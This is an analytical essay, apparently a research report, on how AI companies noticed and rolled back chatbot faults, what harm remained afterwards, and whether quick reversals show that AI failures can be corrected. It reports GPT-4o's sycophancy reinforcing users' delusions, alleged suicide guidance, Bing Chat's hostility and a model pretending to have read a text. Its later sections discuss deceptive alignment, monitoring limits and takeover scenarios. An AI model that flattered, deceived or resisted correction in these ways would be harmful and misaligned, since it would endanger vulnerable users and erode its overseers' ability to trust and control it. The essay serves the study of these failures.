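How quickly a fault was mitigated seems to have depended heavily on how obvious its symptom was. A user could recognize eight of the fifteen faults from a single answer, such as a hostile reply or an English sentence with a Thai greeting in it. The median time to first mitigation was three days for those eight and 30 days for the other seven. GPT-4o's flattery is a borderline case among the eight, since a single compliment is weak evidence of a fault, but moving it to the other group still leaves medians of three days and about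 22. The brevity instruction was hard to spot but lasted only four days, because Anthropic was already investigating other complaints when it added the instruction.

How often each affected user saw a fault mattered more to the speed of the response than how many users it reached. The goblins appeared throughout ChatGPT, but most users would have seen one very rarely. Few people saw Claude's stray characters, yet that fault was over in eight days. The routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days without Anthropic finding it. After the share began to rise on 29 August, Anthropic deployed a fix within six days. Two other Claude bugs were causing complaints by then, so the higher share may not have been the only reason for the quick fix.

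Public answers helped outsiders spot failures, but the company did not always respond quickly. Grok's failures in May and July 2025 ended within a day. Its pictures of undressed people were just as public, and researchers counted thousands of them, but X took about two weeks to impose its first restriction.

Those pictures stood out because the company did not at first treat them as a fault in Grok. Anthropic likewise thought medium effort was the better default, and OpenAI didn't find the goblins alarming. The companies took two weeks, 34 days and about four months, respectively, to first mitigate these faults. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a far larger set of incidents in Microsoft's AI services, where low-severity incidents took much longer to mitigate than serious ones because engineers often left them unresolved. For the public cases, though, the argument is partly circular,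 because outsiders infer whether a company saw a fault from how quickly it acted.

The layer that a company changed, and whether it had an old version ready, mainly affected how quickly it could fix the problem after it decided to act. Replacing a prompt takes hours, and restoring the old GPT-4o took about a day. But the default setting in Claude Code stayed wrong for more than a month, even though defaults are among the easiest things to change. Microsoft and Google had no earlier product to restore, which made the full repair slow, but they could still restrict the new one within days.

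The speed of a response may also depend on who complains. Deepa Gupta's report of a rude "Sydney" had been on a Microsoft support forum for eleven weeks when Bing Chat launched. Microsoft imposed its cap the day after Kevin Roose's column appeared in the New York Times. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) names Musk among the critics of Gemini's pictures. But thousands of less famous people were posting about the same faults by then, so the effect of a prominent complaint is hard to isolate.

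Fifteen faults are enough to suggest these patterns, but not to estimate rates. They come from five companies, and Anthropic accounts for six of them, in two overlapping groups. The factors also tend to occur together. For example, Grok's two fastest reversals involved obvious symptoms, public answers, easily changed instructions and a company that agreed something was wrong. Any one of these could explain the speed, and patterns are easy to find when sorting cases whose outcomes are already known.

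### Which failures are missing?

The table can include only faults that somebody noticed. Suppose companies introduce 10 obvious faults and 100 subtle ones, and people notice all the obvious faults after one day but only 10 of the subtle ones, after 40 days. The average time to notice a known fault would be 20.5 days, and half of the known faults would be obvious, compared with 9% of all faults. The list would also omit the 90 subtle faults that nobody noticed. A later update might remove some of those by accident, and nobody would know how long they had lasted.

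Companies also supply most of the dates. Usually only they can know when a change went live, and their response looks faster if they give a later date for recognizing the problem. For GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI gives the Sunday. Counting from Altman's public reply on the Friday would make the response look two days slower.

Reporters write more about a chatbot that praises Hitler than about one that drops a likely word, and public databases have the same bias. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database draws on media reports, academic papers and government investigations. The database's editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Grok's pictures clearly qualify, but a search is unlikely to find many cases like the goblins or a 3% drop on a coding test.

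*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in that database and 9,218 in a similar monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. It warns researchers to consider how each collection works before counting anything in it. Of the 5,866 reports submitted to the AI Incident Database, 84% came from 123 named contributors, so its contents depend heavily on what a small group of people happens to notice.

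Companies' internal records would fill many of these gaps, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyze incidents that developers don't disclose. It notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice would have companies give authorities a root cause analysis of each serious incident and, as far as they can reconstruct it, the chain of events that led to it. That would make diagnoses easier to compare, but only for incidents serious enough to report.

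### What the companies promised, and what happened next

After each failure, the companies promised to do better. xAI promised 24-hour monitoring in May 2025, but less than eight weeks later, stopping Grok's bad replies still took hours.

OpenAI made a longer list of promises in its account of 2 May 2025. Later events test some of them better than others:

- Block a launch over problems with behavior, including personality, even if the A/B tests look good. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 although employees had noticed its goblins in testing. An odd choice of noun is a much weaker reason for delay than flattery, so this hardly breaks the promise.
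- Give hands-on testing more weight. The employees' reports about GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to add an instruction to Codex, whereas the testers' doubts in April 2025 had not stopped or changed the release. This is a modest improvement.
- Add tests for sycophancy, and improve the other evaluations and A/B tests. GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone still reached users that November, and OpenAI investigated after they complained. Overfamiliarity resembles flattery but isn't the same fault, so a good sycophancy test might have missed it.
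- Test more broadly whether models follow the Model Spec. None of the later cases clearly tests this.
- Let volunteers try some versions early, in an "alpha" phase. OpenAI promised this only for "some cases", so a bad launch without one wouldn't break the promise.
- Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI did so in October 2026, when it published GPT-6 Luna's lower test scores. With the goblins it was much slower. It measured the increase in November 2025 and explained it about five months later.

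Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem focused on finding faults sooner. The company had already added a check for stray characters to its release process. It promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous quality tests on its live servers, and better tools for investigating users' reports.

The following spring, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use at first reproduced the problems users described, which had also happened in 2025. The company's September promises were mainly about the serving stack, and the new faults were in Claude Code, so they don't necessarily show that those promises failed. Anthropic wrote that in 2026 it could "immediately confirm" that the API and the servers behind it were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had taken weeks to find out what was wrong there. If that claim is accurate, its monitoring of the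 serving stack may have improved. The April 2026 fault in structured output, which ended within ten hours, fits this explanation, although its narrow symptom also made it easier to find.

The brevity instruction is harder to excuse. Anthropic didn't run the broader evaluations that revealed the instruction's harm until after the release, and could probably have run them earlier.

In April 2026, Anthropic promised changes that closely matched the faults it had just found. More employees would use the public version of Claude Code, and the automated code reviewer would see more of the surrounding code. Anthropic would run a broad set of evaluations for every model on each change to Claude Code's system prompt, with engineers removing lines one at a time to measure each line's effect. Instructions written for one model would apply only to that model. Changes that might make Claude less capable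 would get a longer trial, called a soak period, and a gradual rollout.

Anthropic also promised to explain its product decisions in more depth, on X and GitHub. Less than seven weeks later, it introduced the hidden safeguards in Fable 5, which it withdrew after two days. Although the promise came in an account of quality problems in Claude Code, the hidden safeguards went against its spirit. The other promises are hard to check from outside, because if a fault is caught at 1% of traffic during a gradual rollout, the public may see no sign of it.

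### Is detection getting faster?

The dates don't show a clear improvement. Bing Chat's first mitigation took ten days in 2023, and the three Claude Code faults of 2026 lasted four, 15 and 34 days. The incidents differ too much to compare the two years.

Anthropic's two episodes are more alike. In 2025, users began to report worse answers in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. In 2026, it began investigating in early March, around when the first of the three changes went live, but did not end the last fault until 20 April. Anthropic seems to have taken complaints seriously sooner in 2026, but that investigation can't be judged by its length alone, because the company introduced two of the three faults after the investigation began.

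Industry-wide measurements would be more useful than such comparisons, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and lists the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an open question. The closest thing to systematic data on how quickly providers find and fix faults comes from inside Microsoft.

Chen and colleagues' study of incidents up to February 2024 found that generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as those in other cloud services. Incidents ended sooner when automatic monitors caught them than when people reported them. One reason is that an alarm often identifies the failing service and links to a troubleshooting guide, while a user can describe only the symptom, such as poor output, which might come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code bug or a badly written request.

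More sensitive monitors raise more false alarms, which leave engineers less time for real incidents. False alarms already made up 11.0% of the alerts from monitors in the AI services, compared with 3.8% in other services. The AI services also had less variety in their monitoring, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with about 74 in other services.

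*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft system that serves AI models. Monitors caught about 74% of these before customers reported them, compared with 61.7% of the generative AI incidents in the earlier study, which at first glance suggests faster detection. But a quarter of April's incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of May's took more than about 49 hours.

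The two percentages measure different things. The later study left out less severe incidents, and few of those it included involved bad answers. About five of its 156 incidents (3%) involved misconfigured models that gave invalid output. In the earlier study, invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely. About 74% of the later study's incidents produced a general server error, which a monitor can easily count.

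Ranganathan and colleagues also describe a case in which the system sometimes produced malformed speech. Other software couldn't read it, so the fault showed up as server errors, which a fluent answer that flattered the user would not have caused.

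## What did withdrawing a change fail to undo?

When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it ended the most extreme behavior but restored a version that was also sycophantic. The rollback could not help people whom ChatGPT had already encouraged in a delusion or a bad decision. OpenAI later removed GPT-4o altogether, which distressed many of the people who had grown attached to it. Users of the companion app Replika had reacted similarly to a change in 2023.

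### Did the rollback end GPT-4o's sycophancy?

After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people were now using an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". That version probably was more balanced than the April update, but it was also one of the updates that Altman had called sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) explain in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI didn't go back further because the restored March version, known internally as GG, had brought gains in math, science and coding that the company did not want to lose.

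The first outside checks were small. CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether the reporter was a god. ChatGPT offered to explore the idea as a metaphor but said no evidence supported it literally. The answer was sensible, but some of the worst reports in April had come from long conversations. Georgetown Law quotes a user who talked to GPT-4o for an hour before it began insisting that they were "a divine messenger from God", so a single question might not have revealed that fault even in the withdrawn version.

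Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, evidently didn't think the rollback had settled the matter. He ran his own sycophancy tests and published them on 8 May in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). He argued that the missing tests were only part of the problem, and asked what they would have shown if OpenAI had run them. The post's subtitle, as listed in the writer Gwern's *'GPT-4 nonfiction' directory*, describes his results as "extremely weird" and includes the words "we're a long way from making AI behave".

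According to a Georgetown Law brief, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes by the end of July and had not arranged for independent verification. The brief also claims that sycophancy persisted, but bases this mostly on how common the problem is across the industry, not on measurements of the restored model.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) later measured GPT-4o's behavior in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They had another language model, Kimi K2, play a user with a delusion, a conspiracy theory or a pseudo-scientific idea in 20-turn conversations. Most researchers test models through the API because it is easier to automate, but Kirgis and colleagues also tested the chat window that ordinary people use, with research assistants copying each message across by hand. They ran 14 scenarios on both GPT-4o and GPT-5 through each route, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research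 assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviors, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

In the chat window, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Each combination had only 14 conversations, and the graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader's scores the researchers used. The study didn't include the withdrawn April version, so it can't show how much the rollback helped. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4o again before these tests.

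GPT-4o did even worse through the API, where it showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior as in the chat window. It suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. Kirgis and colleagues assumed that the same underlying model served both. If they were right, something OpenAI had added to the chat product, such as a system prompt or a filter, was probably suppressing a tendency that was still present in the model's weights.

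### Harm before and after the rollback

Some users were in trouble before the April update. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that these emails had put the new behavior "on our radar". The company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

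Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters describe ChatGPT acting as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer, so the problem continued long after the rollback. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

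Fifty cases can't show how common such crises were among hundreds of millions of users, and some of these people might have become ill without ChatGPT. After releasing GPT-5 in August, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. It also found that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people, seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These figures also don't separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already unwell.

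An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The cause is similarly unclear, since heavy use may have harmed them, but lonely or distressed people may also turn to a chatbot more often.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's replies

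By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The best known came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Raine began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March. It periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and in its last messages it gave him practical instructions. The family sued in August. Kirgis and colleagues cite the family's legal filings for the claim that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5 revealed inadequate testing for this kind of behavior.

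The claims in these suits, and in Arizona's of October 2026, are allegations, and the Times reported no court ruling on any of the five. Raine's conversations about suicide began before OpenAI released the April update, so withdrawing that update could not have removed everything the family complains of.

After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. Altman wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Both claims could be true, because most people prone to delusions may use a chatbot without having a crisis.

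OpenAI made further changes over the rest of 2025. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and an October update was meant to help it recognize distress. The company began searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, encouraged users to take breaks during long sessions, and let parents receive alerts if a child seemed to be planning self-harm.

Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer. The nonprofit Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards for such conversations. The MIT lab also found a marked improvement, except in how GPT-5 responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

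### How GPT-4o came back

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model on 6–7 August 2025, about 100 days after the rollback, and removed GPT-4o for most users. The company saw this as replacing an old model with a better and safer one. But people had been using GPT-4o for more than a year, and thousands of them protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o as an optional "legacy" model for paying users.

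*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One person who used the model as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Other users compared the company to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate.

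Lai argues that the loss of choice helped turn personal grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. This is plausible, but the statistical test gives it only limited support. Lai tested whether posts that described losing a choice were also more likely to use the language of rights, but that language included words about choice and consent, so the two would tend to appear together whatever drove the protest. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, all belonging to people who chose to use the hashtag, so they can't show what share of ChatGPT's users minded the change.

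Not all the complaints were about lost companionship. A model that is safer for someone in a crisis can still be worse at a task someone else depends on. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, quotes a user who had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction. The user wrote that GPT-4o had caught symbolism and subtext without being asked, whereas GPT-5 pretended to have read a story when it clearly hadn't. Another user was relieved to find the older models in the settings and wrote that the world felt "semi-acceptable again".

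Restoring GPT-4o helped these users, who were upset by its removal, but it also exposed them again to the model that Kirgis and colleagues found to be three times as harmful in their scenarios. The people most eager to return to it were probably among the most attached, and some may have been especially vulnerable to its flattery.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to make ChatGPT warmer. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose a personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

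### Replika and the evidence of grief

Replika had caused a similar reaction two and a half years earlier. The app offers users an AI friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 its owner, Luka, abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers in other countries lost it too, and some took the change as a romantic rejection. Luka later restored the feature for some existing users. Italy fined the company 5 million euros in 2025.

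OpenAI had reason to know people could react this way. It had supplied the language model behind Replika around 2020, when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Adler recalled distraught users writing that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". But GPT-4o was sold as a general assistant, so OpenAI may not have expected its users to react like Replika's.

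Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the two cases in *Nature Human Behaviour*, in a study described by the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). They analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after each change. They classified each post's tone and main emotion, and noted any mention of loss or mental health.

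| Measure | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss rose in both forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The study also found that some users felt closer to their AI companions than to most people.

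The increases are large, but they don't measure how many users became unhappy. Upset users have more reason to post. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts in the month before a change, 130 of them negative. If the other 870 posts stay the same and the number of negative ones rises to 533, the negative share goes from 13% to 38%. The extra posts could all come from people who seldom posted before, or from a small group posting several times each. De Freitas acknowledged that Reddit users are a self-selected group who may use these apps more heavily than most, and that words such as "depressed" are not a diagnosis. He expected average users to show the same reaction in a milder form.

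Boles links Replika's larger increase to its focus on intimate relationships. That probably contributed, but the two changes also differed in other ways. Luka removed its feature suddenly. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, though some #Keep4o users complained that they had no warning they would lose the old model. Replika users lost a particular kind of conversation, while ChatGPT users lost a whole model, which paying users soon got back. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

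De Freitas thought attachment to an AI was not always a problem, because it can give people a sense of security and support. But it also makes them vulnerable to the decisions of a company that may have good reasons to change the product. Lai also mentions research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some of its users tried to recreate their companion on another service, which requires believing that the companion can exist outside the original app.

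OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. One reason was that it had found the model's harms hard to mitigate, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*. OpenAI said it had listened to people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and had built that personality into newer models. But people with AI companions told Semafor that the newer models communicated differently and that some users were mourning.

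Semafor interviewed Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion. She was working with a human therapist to reduce her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. For someone like her, suddenly retiring a model takes away a source of comfort and interrupts an attempt to depend on it less. A gradual withdrawal might be easier on such users, but it would expose everyone else to the model for longer.

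A rollback is more valuable when it comes early. The April 2025 update was live for only about five days, so few people had time to build a relationship or a business around it. By August, many had done so with GPT-4o. If users like the faulty behavior, as many liked GPT-4o's warmth, then the longer it stays, the more people its removal will hurt.

### Stopping the cause and repairing the effects

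Withdrawing an update to ordinary software can also leave damage behind. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update file to its customers' Windows computers, which made many of them crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within hours, which stopped the fault from spreading to more machines. But computers that crashed whenever they started couldn't download a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and some stayed down for days.

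Rolling back ChatGPT changes only its later responses. Georgetown Law summarizes the case of a man whom ChatGPT told to give up his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug. Restoring an older model would not prompt him to start taking them again. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on advice meant to make them feel good. A rollback would not reverse a decision to quit a job or leave a partner on such advice.

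A fault may also persist in saved conversations. If a user reopens a long chat from the days of the bad update, the restored model receives the old flattery as part of its input and may continue in the same tone, especially if the user refers to ChatGPT's earlier replies.

OpenAI had no way to identify everyone who had acted on bad advice, whereas an administrator can see that a computer won't start. It could at least have warned people who used ChatGPT while the update was live. Georgetown Law asks whether and how the company told users that they had received answers that could validate doubts or fuel anger. In its first public explanation, OpenAI promised changes to training, testing and user controls, but didn't mention any attempt to contact people whom the update might have misled.

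The second stage deserves attention because most of the harm can occur then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad update leads 1,000 people a day into a harmful decision for five days, and that each person needs 60 days to recover. The total is 5,000 × 60 = 300,000 person-days of harm, nearly all of it after the rollback. Withdrawing the update one day sooner would prevent 60,000 person-days of harm. Helping each person recover 12 days sooner would prevent just as many, but the company would first have to find those people.

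## Do quick reversals show that failures of AI systems without lasting goals can be corrected?

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o after about five days, and xAI ended two of Grok's failures in less than one. Reversals like these seem to support an optimistic argument about AI systems without lasting goals, meaning aims that a system keeps pursuing from one conversation to the next:

- A system without such goals has no reason to hide a fault or resist replacement.
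- Its operators can therefore notice the fault and restore an earlier version.
- So even a failure shared by every copy of the system does limited harm.

The cases only partly show that such failures can be corrected. Companies could withdraw or restrict their chatbots once they decided to, but they often noticed faults late. Whether the harm stays limited also depends on how much damage a fault does each day and how well people can manage without the system.

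### Who makes the argument?

The argument combines ideas from two essays, but neither contains the full argument. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questioned the assumption that advanced AI systems will pursue their goals single-mindedly. The dangerous case is a "utility maximizer", a system that always takes the action that scores best on one fixed measure of outcomes. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could affect the score, including the people who might switch it off.

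Grace pointed out that a system can be useful without working this way. She imagined one that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", but never looks for new ways to get houses tidied or tries to improve itself. She called such systems "weak pseudo-agents" and thought businesses might often prefer them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She also argued that seizing power makes sense only for a system with long-term goals. For example, someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game gathering resources to invest in better chess.

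Grace wrote that present systems "aren't the concern" and that existential risk from AI was still a reasonable worry, though she didn't see why anyone would think disaster overwhelmingly likely. A reader commented beneath her essay that a powerful enough system could do great damage in very little time, even if it had only short-term goals.

The claim that such failures can be corrected comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who had disputed the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible". They argue that if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". They also expect organizations to withhold important decisions from a system until it has proved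 reliable in less important ones.

Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But ChatGPT shows how people can start using an AI system for important decisions without a gradual rollout to those uses. OpenAI offered it as a general assistant, and some users consulted it about their medication without any organization first deciding that it was reliable enough.

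Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehavior might destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They compare dependence on a single model with the spread of computer worms through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and they recommend avoiding such concentration. The optimistic conclusion therefore also assumes that no single model has become too widespread.

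### What the cases show about withdrawal

None of the fifteen faults compared earlier shows any sign that the model acted to prevent its own withdrawal. The delays came from people, tests and incentives. Anthropic kept Claude Code's lower effort setting for 34 days because it thought most users would prefer it, and OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o because its trial results looked good.

Bing Chat came closest to objecting. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), including one in which the chatbot called a user a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". But these were only messages, and they didn't stop Microsoft from capping conversations a few days later.

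Fifteen cases without resistance are limited evidence that AI systems won't resist correction. Even if the cases were independent trials, a system that resisted 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never resisting in fifteen trials, because 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. More importantly, a chatbot that can only answer messages has no access to the company's release process, so its operators could have withdrawn it just as easily if it had somehow had a lasting goal of staying in use. The cases show that withdrawal works on systems without such access, whatever their goals.

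People can also oppose a model's withdrawal. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, thousands of users protested, and the company brought it back within days. A model can become hard to replace because its users like it, even if it has no goals.

A fault can be hard to see even when the system has no motive to hide it. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because nobody was measuring it and users rated it well. Even after a company finds a fault, it may have no version without it to restore, as OpenAI discovered when GPT-5.5 inherited the goblin habit.

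### Harm before the reversal

A quick reversal shortens a failure but does not undo the harm already done, and a fault in a popular service can hurt many people each day.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that society can reduce the daily harm before anyone finds the fault. They put most of the protection outside the model. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they recommend email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work even if nobody knows that a particular model is misbehaving. They also support early warning systems and mandatory reporting of harmful events. They call this approach "resilience".

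This answer works well for attacks on computer systems but less well for bad advice, because no filter stands between a flattering chatbot and the person reading it. Resilience also has to exist before the failure. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it. They don't expect to prevent all harm. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that institutions will have to "react nimbly" to effects nobody can foresee. Much of their disagreement with more worried writers is about how much harm could occur before anyone reacts.

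Dung and Mai (2025) point out that several layers of protection help only if they don't all fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, one fault in a thousand gets past all three, but if the checks all miss the same faults, one in ten does. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o shared a blind spot with the model's training, since both relied on users' approval.

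### Faults that users like

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide much of the pressure to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. That pressure depends on customers recognizing the errors, and they may not recognize flattery as one.

*AI as Normal Technology* compares transport with social media. When a vehicle crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and researchers still dispute them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market forces were arguably inadequate there and that regulators were slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. Flattery is in the second group, since the user enjoys it and any harm may appear months later.

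Users complained about GPT-4o within days and OpenAI listened, which a defender of the optimistic argument could cite, but those complaints were about an extreme case. Milder flattery existed before the April update and remained after the rollback. Sanmi Koyejo, who studies trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would probably require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. If he is right, restoring an earlier version can remove a sudden increase in flattery without reducing the ordinary level.

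### When society can't do without the system

A company can switch off a chatbot for a day without much trouble. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a world where that is no longer true in *What failure looks like* (2019). His account of a sudden collapse goes roughly as follows:

- Developers train huge numbers of AI systems and keep those that perform well. Some of these may seek influence, since performing well is a good way to get it.
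- At first these systems gain influence by being useful. Businesses, governments and armies come to depend on them.
- Small failures occur from time to time, and people fix them.
- Eventually society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", one in which many automated systems fail together.
- A war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts a few systems. Their failures create conditions that other systems never met in training, so those fail too.
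- Systems that seek influence now have less reason to cooperate, because they gain more from controlling what comes after the catastrophe.

Christiano's full scenario involves influence-seeking systems, which have lasting goals, so an argument about systems without such goals doesn't cover it. But dependence and cascading failure don't require goals. Suppose hospitals order medicines through one AI system and keep a week's supply. If the system failed and was fixed by a one-day rollback like GPT-4o's, the hospitals would have little trouble. The correction for Claude's routing fault took 12 to 14 days to reach every platform, and with a delay that long, the hospitals would run out of medicines unless staff could still order by hand.

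People may also become less skilled at running and repairing these systems. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI may take over this work too. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated enough work to AI, they would have no alternative to it and the systems could stop them from taking the work back. "Eventually, you're not going to be able to roll back those changes," he said.

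Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will keep control. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it, much as factory workers now monitor automated assembly lines. They accept that companies will be tempted to remove people from the process, but think the resulting errors will discourage this. Their prediction is most plausible where errors show up quickly, because a company whose system has worked well for ten years has little reason to keep paying people who could take over its work.

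Quick reversals can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to find and correct failures, and Christiano expects the same in the years before a collapse. He also warned that if people get good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to alert them to the danger.

### Systems that behave well until it is too late

Some researchers worry about "deceptive alignment", in which a system with harmful goals behaves well until it has enough power to act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on protections outside the model if these checks fail.

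Christiano was less confident about such checks. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. He argued that a check works only while the checker understands more than the system it is checking. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will need other AI systems to do the checking, and those might have the same fault.

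Withdrawing ordinary chatbots can't show who is right. A model without lasting goals would not resist being withdrawn, and neither would one that was waiting for a better opportunity to resist. Someone who thought the second possibility was 5% likely should therefore still think so after seeing any number of rollbacks without resistance.

Grace offers a reason to doubt that harmful goals must lead to disaster. She rewrote the usual argument about AI with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. She acknowledged that corporations may be safer because they consist of people. Employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

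### How people read Bing Chat in 2023

Bing Chat prompted an early debate among researchers about whether a chatbot's hostility was evidence of dangerous goals. Hubinger was surprised by how badly Microsoft and OpenAI appeared to have fine-tuned the model. He also raised a "scary hypothesis" that Bing used a larger model and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. He cited his own earlier research as some evidence for this.

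In the comments on Hubinger's post, the writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had hurriedly trained a GPT-4 model on sample dialogues and skipped reinforcement learning. Another commenter cautioned that the earlier research had found the worrying tendencies in models playing an "Assistant" character, so developers might avoid them with different prompts or training. Later events make poor training a more likely explanation for Bing's behavior than size alone. Microsoft lengthened Bing's conversations within months, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in ChatGPT without a similar scandal.

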